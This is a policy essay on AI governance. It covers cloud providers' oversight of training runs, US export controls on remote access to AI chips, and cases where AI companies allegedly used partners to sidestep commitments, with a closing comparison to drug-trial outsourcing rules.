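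Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that customer checks work much better for companies that rent thousands of chips for months than for inference, the running of finished models. Inference providers handle enormous numbers of small requests, many from other software, and monitoring individual requests intrudes far more on privacy than recording the size of a training run. This matters because a model can now become more capable after training by spending longer on each problem, and a scheme that covered only large training runs would miss that improvement. Ansari examines 20 ways of overseeing inference and rates none as adequate when the organisation running the model has the resources of a state.

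### Who runs the machines for OpenAI and Anthropic?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its computing contracts, and the announced totals mix firm orders with plans that may change. In the table below, the Lambda deal dates from 2026 and the others from autumn 2025.

| Customer | Supplier | Announced size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services |
| OpenAI | Oracle | More than $300 billion over five years |
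| OpenAI | Amazon Web Services | $38 billion over seven years |
| Anthropic | Google | Up to one million of Google's own AI chips |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion of cloud services |
| Anthropic | Lambda | $35 billion |

The list leaves out some suppliers mentioned earlier, including Amazon and Nscale for Anthropic and Nvidia for OpenAI.

Both companies have good reasons to use many suppliers. No single supplier has enough chips, and a customer with several can bargain. But keeping the weights safe then depends on the security and staff of every supplier that holds a copy.

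#### Who guards the weights?

According to Heim and colleagues, the cloud provider normally looks after the building, the hardware and the network, and keeps its customers' work separate. The customer decides who may log in, protects its own data and trains its employees. A careless engineer at Anthropic or a bribed technician at a Google data centre could therefore let a thief in, even if the other company's security was good.

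When both sides follow good practice, Heim and colleagues think the weights are fairly safe from opportunistic attackers but "almost certainly" not from government-backed hackers. Belfield was more pessimistic, writing in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. Both judgements are now at least two years old, and the companies say they have since invested heavily in security. Outsiders can't compare security at individual sites because the companies, understandably, don't publish the details.

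Anthropic's promise to protect its models still applies at a rented site, but the company has to get Google or Lambda to do their share, presumably by contract.

#### Who could stop a training run?

The AI company can stop its own training run at any time. The cloud provider could also stop it, since it controls the machines, and Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible. Stopping one dangerous model while the customer's other work continues is harder. The provider normally can't see which job belongs to which model, so it would need the customer's help or would have to shut off much more than it wanted to.

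Microsoft seems unlikely to cut off OpenAI's computing power on safety grounds on its own initiative, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and would lose one of its biggest customers. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic, so if it cut Anthropic off on safety grounds, many people would suspect a commercial motive. There seems to be no public example of a cloud provider stopping a frontier training run because it thought the model was dangerous. A customer with five suppliers could also move the work elsewhere, although moving a very large run would take time.

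A law could give the provider less choice. Heim and colleagues suggest barring providers from supplying computing power above a threshold until the developer shows that it has notified the government. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, came fairly close to this. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. SB 53 has no such requirement for cloud providers.

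Any such law would also have to deal with companies that own their data centres. When Google trains Gemini, it is both the developer and the provider, and nobody else holds independent records. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by calling its computing "internal".

### Renting chips that a company can't buy

The US export controls of October 2022 didn't stop Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips for use in a neighbouring country, so in October 2023 the Commerce Department also restricted exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China.

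That phrase left a gap because, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule didn't expressly address whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a company in Beijing that only rented time on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had earlier advised that selling computing capacity wasn't covered, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and reports that the cloud industry widely relied on it.

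A Chinese company that couldn't lawfully buy an advanced Nvidia chip could apparently still rent one lawfully. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. The timing is good evidence that the controls pushed demand abroad. It is weaker evidence about any particular company, since some Chinese firms also have customers in South-East Asia and would want computers near them anyway.

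Smuggling chips is different from renting them out, though both can involve the same companies and buildings. A Malaysian data centre that keeps its Nvidia chips in Malaysia and sells computing time to a company in Beijing is renting them out. Sending the chips on to Beijing, or lying about where they are going, is smuggling, which was illegal throughout.

#### The reported cases

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. The arrangement looks like a plain rental. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with US export rules. It was probably right about the export rules, as most people then understood the law.

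A more disputed case concerns Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged in a social media post that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia-equipped servers in Thailand with the help of distilled American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The post isn't proof, and it combines two complaints, one about the servers and one about distillation. Renting the servers, if Moonshot did so, may have been lawful.

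Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The company told the New York Times in 2025 that it complied with the law, including US export controls.

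The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) traces the Megaspeed case back to 2024, when the Commerce Department opened an investigation. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites before the US Justice Department took over the criminal case. Singapore and Malaysia are looking into whether servers that passed through Malaysia were then shipped elsewhere.

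The handling of the case has become controversial. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department handed the case over after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The listing shows that officials took the suspicion seriously, but it isn't a criminal conviction.

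Nvidia's position has shifted. In July 2025, the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was "no evidence" of AI chips being diverted. By November 2026, Nvidia was telling data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. The same article reports that restricted Nvidia chips had been found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Nvidia has also announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify where its chips are.

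The 51% requirement would limit how much an operator depends on Chinese customers, but a large operator could meet it and still rent them enough chips to train a very capable model.

### How Washington tried to close the gap

The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also set out a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and it put nothing comparable in place for the next year and a half.

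The Remote Access Security Act would let the US Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled technology as it regulates exports. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The same month, the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for selling somewhat less advanced chips to China, under which the buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

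In June the Commerce Department confirmed that advanced chips for a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). That still left the question of rentals. In August The Information reported that the department was drafting a rule on them, and the department released an interim version in mid-November, days after Huang had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. (Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later.)

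| Measure | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule, proposed January 2024 | Make US cloud providers verify foreign customers | No final rule seems to have followed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Require licences for advanced chips almost worldwide | Commerce never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce regulate remote access | The House has passed it; it isn't law |
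| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Require licences for large rentals to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November; comments close on 19 January 2027 |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the November rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, although news reports gave different starting dates.

#### What the new rule requires

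The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

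The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters do not need these licences if they meet reporting requirements.

A supplier can't escape the rule by not asking who a data centre's customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" under export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre serves Chinese companies and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. They must also tell the buyer that it will need its own licence if it later starts renting to such companies. The rule covers indirect access too, so it still applies when there is an intermediary between the data centre and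 the Chinese company.

The threshold, at one data centre or across linked ones, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips can work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. INF Tech's 2,300 newer and faster chips would far exceed it.

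This limits the speed of training, whereas the thresholds in AI laws count total training compute. If 750 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second without a pause, they would take about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the limit without a licence and train a respectable model, but a frontier model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

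The licence exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products in online shops or videos on social media, will be awkward to police. A data centre normally can't see what its customers' programs do. To apply the exemption, it will have to trust what the customer says or inspect the work more closely than most customers would like.

#### Does the Commerce Department have the power?

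Lawyers disagree about whether the rule would survive in court. WilmerHale notes that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. Before the rule came out, an attorney at Baker McKenzie told The Information that it was "widely acknowledged" that the department couldn't regulate remote access.

The department calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and has drafted it to require a licence for supplying or transferring the chips, which export law clearly covers. That should help with new shipments, but it may help less when a foreign company already owns the chips and takes on a new customer.

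*BIS Buys a New Toaster* interprets the department as going further and claiming that rentals to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. If so, companies that followed the department's earlier advice were breaking the law. That claim is hard to reconcile with the text of the rule, which refers to a "new control" and gives data centres 90 days to obtain licences for services they already provide.

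The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Congress could settle the question of authority. If the Senate doesn't pass the Remote Access Security Act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers also want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on remote access to the most advanced chips.

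### Should the gap be closed?

The argument for closing this loophole is that if the United States won't sell a chip to a Chinese company because of what the company might train on it, it makes little sense to let the company train the same model on the same kind of chip in Malaysia. Mike Lawler, the Republican who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The Commerce Department says that models trained this way could support weapons development and cyber-attacks.

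Egan and Heim accepted in 2023 that the gap was a security problem but opposed a blanket ban. They argued that a provider can see how much a customer uses a rented chip and switch it off at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. They proposed keeping rentals generally legal, checking customers, and blocking large rentals only to companies on the Entity List. They warned that a ban would make American companies lose business and push China to build its own chips or rent elsewhere.

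A weakness in their argument is that a trained model can be copied. Once a customer has finished training and downloaded the weights, the provider can't take the model back by switching off the chips. Cutting off access therefore helps only if the provider notices a problem during the run, and providers normally can't see what a model is for.

Still, US policies on selling and renting chips are hard to reconcile, because a chip that a company in China owns is harder to control than the same chip rented in Malaysia. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that President Trump defended sales of chips below the most advanced level as "a good thing, not a bad thing" on the day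 the remote-access rule came out.

Other critics worry about the effect on friendly countries. Blaze Media's opinion piece *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) agrees that the gap is real but says the House bill goes too far, because it would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access by foreigners generally. It argues that allies who fear losing access will build alternatives. The November rule partly answers this objection because it targets companies from embargoed countries. But even a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers now has more paperwork, and Malaysia's government may resent appearing on a list of smuggling risks.

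The rule applies to the chips wherever they are, so customers can't avoid it just by moving to a cloud provider outside the United States. They would need a provider whose machines contain no controlled American technology, which probably means Chinese chips. How many customers switch depends on how good those chips become, and the controls give China a reason to improve them.

Customers seem to have lost little privacy so far. A data centre can find out who owns a customer without reading its data, and only large customers are affected. Customers would lose more privacy if regulators began to ask what each one was training, which the exemption for recommender systems may lead them to do. Foreign governments that rent computing power from American companies may also wonder what the provider records about them and who in Washington can read it.

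Ownership checks will catch companies that answer honestly more easily than those that conceal their owners. American bank regulators have struggled for years with shell companies, which exist mainly to hide who is behind them, and a shell company can rent chips as easily as it can open a bank account. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Their applications could give the US government a much better picture of who rents American chips abroad, though only for the data centres that apply.

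## Have companies used partners to do what they had said they would not do?

The Chinese companies that rented American chips abroad had never promised not to use them. A more serious charge is that a company made a promise, or had a legal duty, and then used a partner to avoid it. Critics have said something like this about OpenAI, Google, Stability AI, Microsoft and Amazon.

Each case raises the same three questions: whether the commitment would have applied if the company had done the work itself, whether it stopped applying because a partner did the work, and whether the company used the partner for that purpose.

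### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint process in 2021 for reviewing new models. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go before a joint Deployment Safety Board ahead of its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would naturally include Microsoft's use of an OpenAI model in its own products, so this commitment covered the partner explicitly. (The paper dates from October 2023, and the exact rules that applied a year earlier aren't public.)

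In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the same behaviour months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, but did not specify in that statement which model the Indian users were talking to in 2022.

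The allegation about the safety board became public in June 2024, in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said some employees there believed that Microsoft's test in India had used GPT-4 before its release. He had heard that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the product more widely.

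Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied it, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. The evidence at that point was thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and that it rested on what "some employees believed".

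The evidence has since become much stronger. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board. The New Yorker returned to the story in April 2026. According to a summary of the article in Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. After the article came out, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

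Microsoft's 2024 denial was therefore wrong about the model, though Shaw may not have known that. The confirmation, as Madhyamam relays it, doesn't cover the missing approval. That claim still depends on insiders, and the same few people may have spoken to all three writers. Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about a test that OpenAI had advised against, which is slightly puzzling. Perhaps "leadership" means the board, since one director, Tasha McCauley, reportedly found out in an informal conversation after a board meeting.

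The answer to the first question is yes, because the review would have applied if OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public in India itself. The second question is harder to answer. By Microsoft's description, the commitment applied throughout. If the insiders are right, Microsoft, as the partner, broke a rule that covered it.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI used Microsoft to avoid the review. If OpenAI had wanted Microsoft to skip a safety check, it would have been unlikely to advise against the test. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a similar disagreement over the main launch. OpenAI warned that reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time, and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Microsoft probably wanted to move quickly.

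OpenAI's conduct afterwards is harder to defend. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam. A partner that faces no consequences for skipping a review has little reason to wait for the next one. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

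Microsoft did enforce the rule on another occasion. In April 2024, it withdrew WizardLM-2, a model that its researchers in Beijing had published without the required safety testing, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. But that was an embarrassing lapse by a small research team, the model was already public, and withdrawing it hurt Microsoft far less than delaying Bing would have.

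### Project Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, uses AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it through a contractor, ECS Federal, so Google's name didn't appear on the main contract. When the news came out in March 2018, Google told Fortune (2018) that its technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

Google had also outsourced some of the work. Emails obtained by The Intercept (2019) show that in October 2017 it sent raw images to CrowdFlower, a labelling vendor later renamed Figure Eight, with instructions for marking the objects in them. The images came from wide-area motion imagery, which is continuous aerial footage of a large area. Over the next month, Google's engineers improved the instructions and the results got better. The finished system was meant to let an official "click on a building and see everything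 associated with it".

The labellers didn't know any of this. A former crowd worker told The Intercept that Figure Eight's contributors never learn who will benefit from the data, a comment Gizmodo repeated.

Google's employees found out about the project. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter against it in April 2018, and several resigned, according to AI Business (2019). In June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. It then published AI principles promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Gizmodo puts the Pentagon work that Google gave up at as much as $346 million, though this was the amount Google's executives had hoped for, not a signed amount.

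Google sent the images to CrowdFlower for labelling about eight months before it promised anything, so there was no commitment to escape. Companies commonly used crowd workers to label images, and the platform's secrecy applied to its other clients too. Nothing in the emails, as The Intercept describes them, suggests that Google chose CrowdFlower to keep the project quiet.

Still, the case shows how outsourcing can affect whether a company makes a commitment. Google made its promise because thousands of people inside the company knew about the project and objected. The crowd workers could not know about the project or object to it. If Google had outsourced more of the work to people like them, employees might not have written the letter and Google might not have made the promise.

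#### What happened after Google withdrew

Google didn't stop immediately, as it had promised only not to renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. That month, The Intercept reported on an email to staff from Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs. Walker wrote that another company would take over the work and would use Google's ordinary cloud computing for some of it, but not Google's AI services. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, later became one of Maven's main contractors.

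This arrangement is more plausibly a way around a commitment than the labelling was. Google had ended its own image-recognition contract, as promised, and renting out general-purpose computers is arguably not an "AI application" covered by its principles. But the employees' letter had said that Google "should not be in the business of war", and an employee who signed it might see little difference between running the software and renting out the machines it ran on.

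The promise may not have covered the new arrangement, but there is no evidence that Google intended this. Walker told the staff about the arrangement, and a cloud provider that refused every customer with a military contract would have to turn away many companies. In February 2025, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, so it no longer needs a partner to do such work.

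### Datasets collected by volunteers and universities

Image generators are trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, many of them under copyright. Universities and non-profit groups often gather this data for research, and companies then use the result in commercial products. In *AI Data Laundering* (2022), the technology writer Andy Baio argued that this practice separates the ownership of models from their practical uses, making it "a kind of data laundering" that shields companies from accountability.

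His main example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that most people associate with Stability AI. Researchers at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich developed the method behind it, and Stability AI donated the compute. The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion image-text pairs from the German non-profit LAION. *LAION Roars* reports that volunteers put it together for roughly $10,000.

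Stability AI had close links with LAION's volunteers. According to Law360, artists who sued the company alleged that LAION had engineers from Stability AI and Google and received money from Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive. Mostaque had called himself "the biggest backer of LAION" in 2022.

#### Did the legal responsibility move?

The relevant commitment is copyright law, which would certainly have applied if Stability AI had gathered the pictures itself. Whether it still applied when others gathered them depends on who copied what.

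LAION-5B contains web addresses and captions, not the pictures. Anyone who trains a model on it has to download the pictures again, which makes a second set of copies. LAION's legal position therefore protects only LAION's copies, and the company that trains the model needs its own defence, such as fair use in the United States.

In Germany, the non-profit LAION did get a legal advantage that a company wouldn't have had. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued it for downloading one of his pictures to check that the caption matched the image. In September 2024, a Hamburg court held that an exception for scientific research allowed this, even though companies later used the dataset. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

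German law has a safeguard against the kind of laundering that Baio described. A research organisation loses the exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with Stability AI, but the court found that he hadn't shown preferential access. That would have been hard to show, because LAION published its data for everyone. A similar group that gave its data to one backer first would have a weaker claim to the exception.

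In the United States, the non-profits have mostly avoided being sued. Law360 found that many complaints against AI companies mentioned groups such as LAION without naming them as defendants, but the lawyers it interviewed didn't think this meant the groups could escape liability. Stability AI has been sued despite the arrangement. In August 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the artists' main copyright claims against the company to go ahead.

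The location of the computers has mattered more in Britain. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025, the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims. Renting machines in another country gave Stability AI more protection in Britain than LAION did, although there is no sign that it chose them for that reason.

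#### What the people involved wanted

LAION's purpose, at least, does not appear to have been evasion. Its co-founder Christoph Schuhmann teaches physics and computer science at a German school, and Gulf News describes the dataset as his "passion project". According to Fortune (2023), he said he wanted to keep a handful of powerful companies from controlling AI. LAION also released an earlier dataset of 400 million pairs in 2021, a year before Stable Diffusion came out. Google, which could easily have paid for its own dataset, used LAION's data too.

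Nobody seems to have produced a message or testimony showing that Stability AI funded the volunteers for legal cover. It may have donated for other reasons, and a company can benefit from a legal advantage it didn't plan.

Shared projects like this also make it harder to say who should have checked the data. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. Stability AI replied that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and had taken steps against misuse "since taking over the exclusive development" of the model. That left responsibility for the earlier period with a university, a group of volunteers and another start-up, Runway, none of which had promised to check the dataset's five billion links.

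### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection, a start-up with its own chatbot, and most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft also reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company, with a new chief executive and a different business. Several larger deals have followed the same pattern.

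| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Two founders and most of the staff |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | $330 million | The chief executive and much of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and some researchers |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and some researchers |
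| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, the president and some engineers |

The commitment here is merger law. In the United States, a company that buys another's shares or assets above a certain value has to notify the authorities first and then wait. Microsoft's payment was more than five times the 2024 threshold of $119.5 million. But hiring people isn't a purchase of assets, and neither, generally, is a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license the same technology to others. A company can therefore obtain a start-up's staff and technology without having to notify the authorities.

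These hires left safety commitments in place, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had their own safety pledges, which applied to whatever their new employees built. Merger review still matters to AI governance because it is one of the few ways a government can stop a handful of companies from absorbing their competitors.

#### What the authorities found

European authorities have examined the Inflection deal most closely, and the licence-and-hire structure didn't fool them.

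The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger under British law. Microsoft had taken on a team with its know-how and the rights to use what the team had built, which together counted as a business. The authority then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Microsoft had argued that hiring talent promotes competition and that regulators shouldn't treat it as a merger.

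The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for an automatic review. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to review it anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an unrelated case, that countries couldn't refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. In November 2024, Germany's competition authority concluded that the deal was a merger but that Inflection did too little business in Germany for a review.

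If Microsoft had bought Inflection outright, the Commission and the German authority would have faced the same limits. In Europe, then, the deal either was reviewed or escaped review for reasons unrelated to its structure. The structure seems to have mattered in the United States, where it probably removed the duty to notify regulators in advance.

American authorities can investigate a deal even if the companies did not have to report it. According to press reports, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, and the Justice Department has looked into Google's deal with Character.AI. Google replied that Character.AI remained a separate company in which it had no ownership stake. None of these investigations seems to have led to a public finding against the deals. In January 2026, the FTC's chairman said the agency would examine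 whether companies were using such deals to avoid review.

#### Was avoiding review the purpose?

Microsoft had a motive to avoid formally acquiring Inflection. Fortune (2024) wrote that it was "impossible to imagine" that Microsoft could have done so without a challenge from regulators. Two months before the deal, the FTC had opened an inquiry into Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft's announcement called the deal an "organizational update" and said that "several members" of Inflection's team would join. This understated the deal, in which Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff.

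There are innocent explanations too. Microsoft wanted the people more than the company, and a licence is quicker than a purchase and avoids taking on the start-up's debts and lawsuits. Avoiding months of regulatory delay may have been just one more advantage. Microsoft would still have chosen the deal partly to avoid review, but not to hide a merger that the authorities would have blocked. The UK authority's decision suggests that they might well have approved it.

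The most direct allegation comes from a whistleblower who, according to the Washington Post, told US regulators that Amazon had structured its 2024 licence-and-hire agreement with Covariant, a robotics start-up, to avoid antitrust scrutiny. An insider's complaint is better evidence of intent than a journalist's guess, but no authority seems to have upheld this one.

A licence doesn't reliably protect the larger company from other kinds of liability either. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims against Google as well as Character.AI over the death of her son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots. Google said the two companies were entirely separate. In January 2026, both companies agreed to settle the case.

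### Military customers

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. Microsoft had the right to sell the same models through its cloud service under its own terms, which contained no such ban. In June 2023, Microsoft opened that service to US government customers. A research-information centre in the Defense Department confirmed to Bloomberg that it would experiment with the models.

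OpenAI's ban would have applied if the centre had gone to OpenAI directly, but the centre went to Microsoft, whose terms were different. This is the clearest example here of a commitment that did not apply when the customer went through a partner, though the centre manages research documents and its work is far removed from combat.

In a more worrying case, The Intercept later reported that Microsoft had given the Defense Department a presentation in October 2023 that suggested using OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to help train battle-management systems. OpenAI said it had played no part in the presentation and that its policies forbade using its tools to develop weapons. Microsoft said the slides showed potential uses.

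Neither example proves that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to get around the ban. Microsoft's right to sell the models came from its investment and covered customers in general, and both companies announced their partnership publicly. But OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to accept the same limit, and it apparently didn't. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped the general ban on military use but kept its rule against developing weapons.

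Anthropic took a different approach when it began supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir in November 2024. It had already announced that it would adjust its usage policy for selected government customers, while still forbidding uses such as designing weapons and domestic surveillance. So the limits were meant to apply even when agencies used Claude through Palantir.

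Anthropic's usage policies are difficult to apply on a classified network, because the company can't easily see what happens there. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic wouldn't say whether this was true but said that any use had to comply with its policies.

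The same month, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses of Claude, because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The dispute suggests that selling through Palantir had not freed the military from Anthropic's limits, since otherwise neither side would have had much reason to fight over them.

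### How the cases compare

OpenAI's ban on military use clearly did not apply when Microsoft sold the models. The duty to notify US authorities of a merger probably did not apply to the licence-and-hire deals, and Google's withdrawal from Maven may not have covered the cloud computing Google rented to Maven's successor. In India, the commitment still applied, but Microsoft reportedly ignored it.

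There is no proof in any of these cases that a company used a partner to escape a commitment. The evidence is strongest for the licence-and-hire deals, because the companies had an obvious motive and one insider has made a formal complaint, but those deals were also among the most openly announced. The test in India was the least open, and it is the only case in which the company's public account turned out to be false.

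| Case | Would the commitment have applied in-house? | Did it stop applying? | Evidence of purpose | Lawful and open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Yes | No, but Microsoft reportedly didn't follow it | Microsoft reportedly ignored OpenAI's advice; none that OpenAI planned it | Not announced, and Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4; no finding that it was unlawful |
| Maven labelling, 2017 | No, Google had made no promise yet | Not applicable | None | No finding that it was unlawful; the workers didn't know |
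| Google's cloud for Maven, 2019 | Yes | Possibly | None | No finding that it was unlawful; Google told its staff |
| LAION's data and Stability AI | Yes | Partly, for LAION's own copies in Germany | None; LAION's stated aim was open access | Open; lawful for LAION in Germany, unsettled for Stability AI in the US |
| Licence-and-hire deals | Yes | Probably, for advance notice in the US | A motive and one whistleblower's allegation | Announced; the UK cleared Inflection, and no US finding is known |
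| OpenAI's models sold by Microsoft | Yes, until January 2024 | Yes | None | Announced; no finding that it was unlawful |
| Claude supplied through Palantir | Yes | No, though it is hard to check | None | Announced; no finding that it was unlawful |

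## Which rules keep responsibility with the company that commissions the work?

OpenAI's ban on military use didn't bind customers who came through Microsoft. Drug companies, banks and virus researchers also outsource risky work, and the authorities that oversee them have tried several ways to keep someone responsible for it.

### Drug trials

A drug company often hires a contract research organisation to run a trial of its medicine on people. US regulations call the drug company the sponsor, which eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* defines as the person who "takes responsibility for and initiates" the study.

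Under section 312.52 of those regulations, a sponsor may transfer some or all of its duties to the contractor, but only in writing. If it transfers only some, the document must describe each one. Any duty not described stays with the sponsor, according to LegalFix's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization*. The contractor must follow the regulations for the duties it takes on. In its application to the FDA, the US medicines regulator, the sponsor must name the contractor and list the transferred duties.

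If a rule like this one had legally required background checks on Halden's virologists, the vendor contract, which didn't mention the checks, would have left that duty with Halden.

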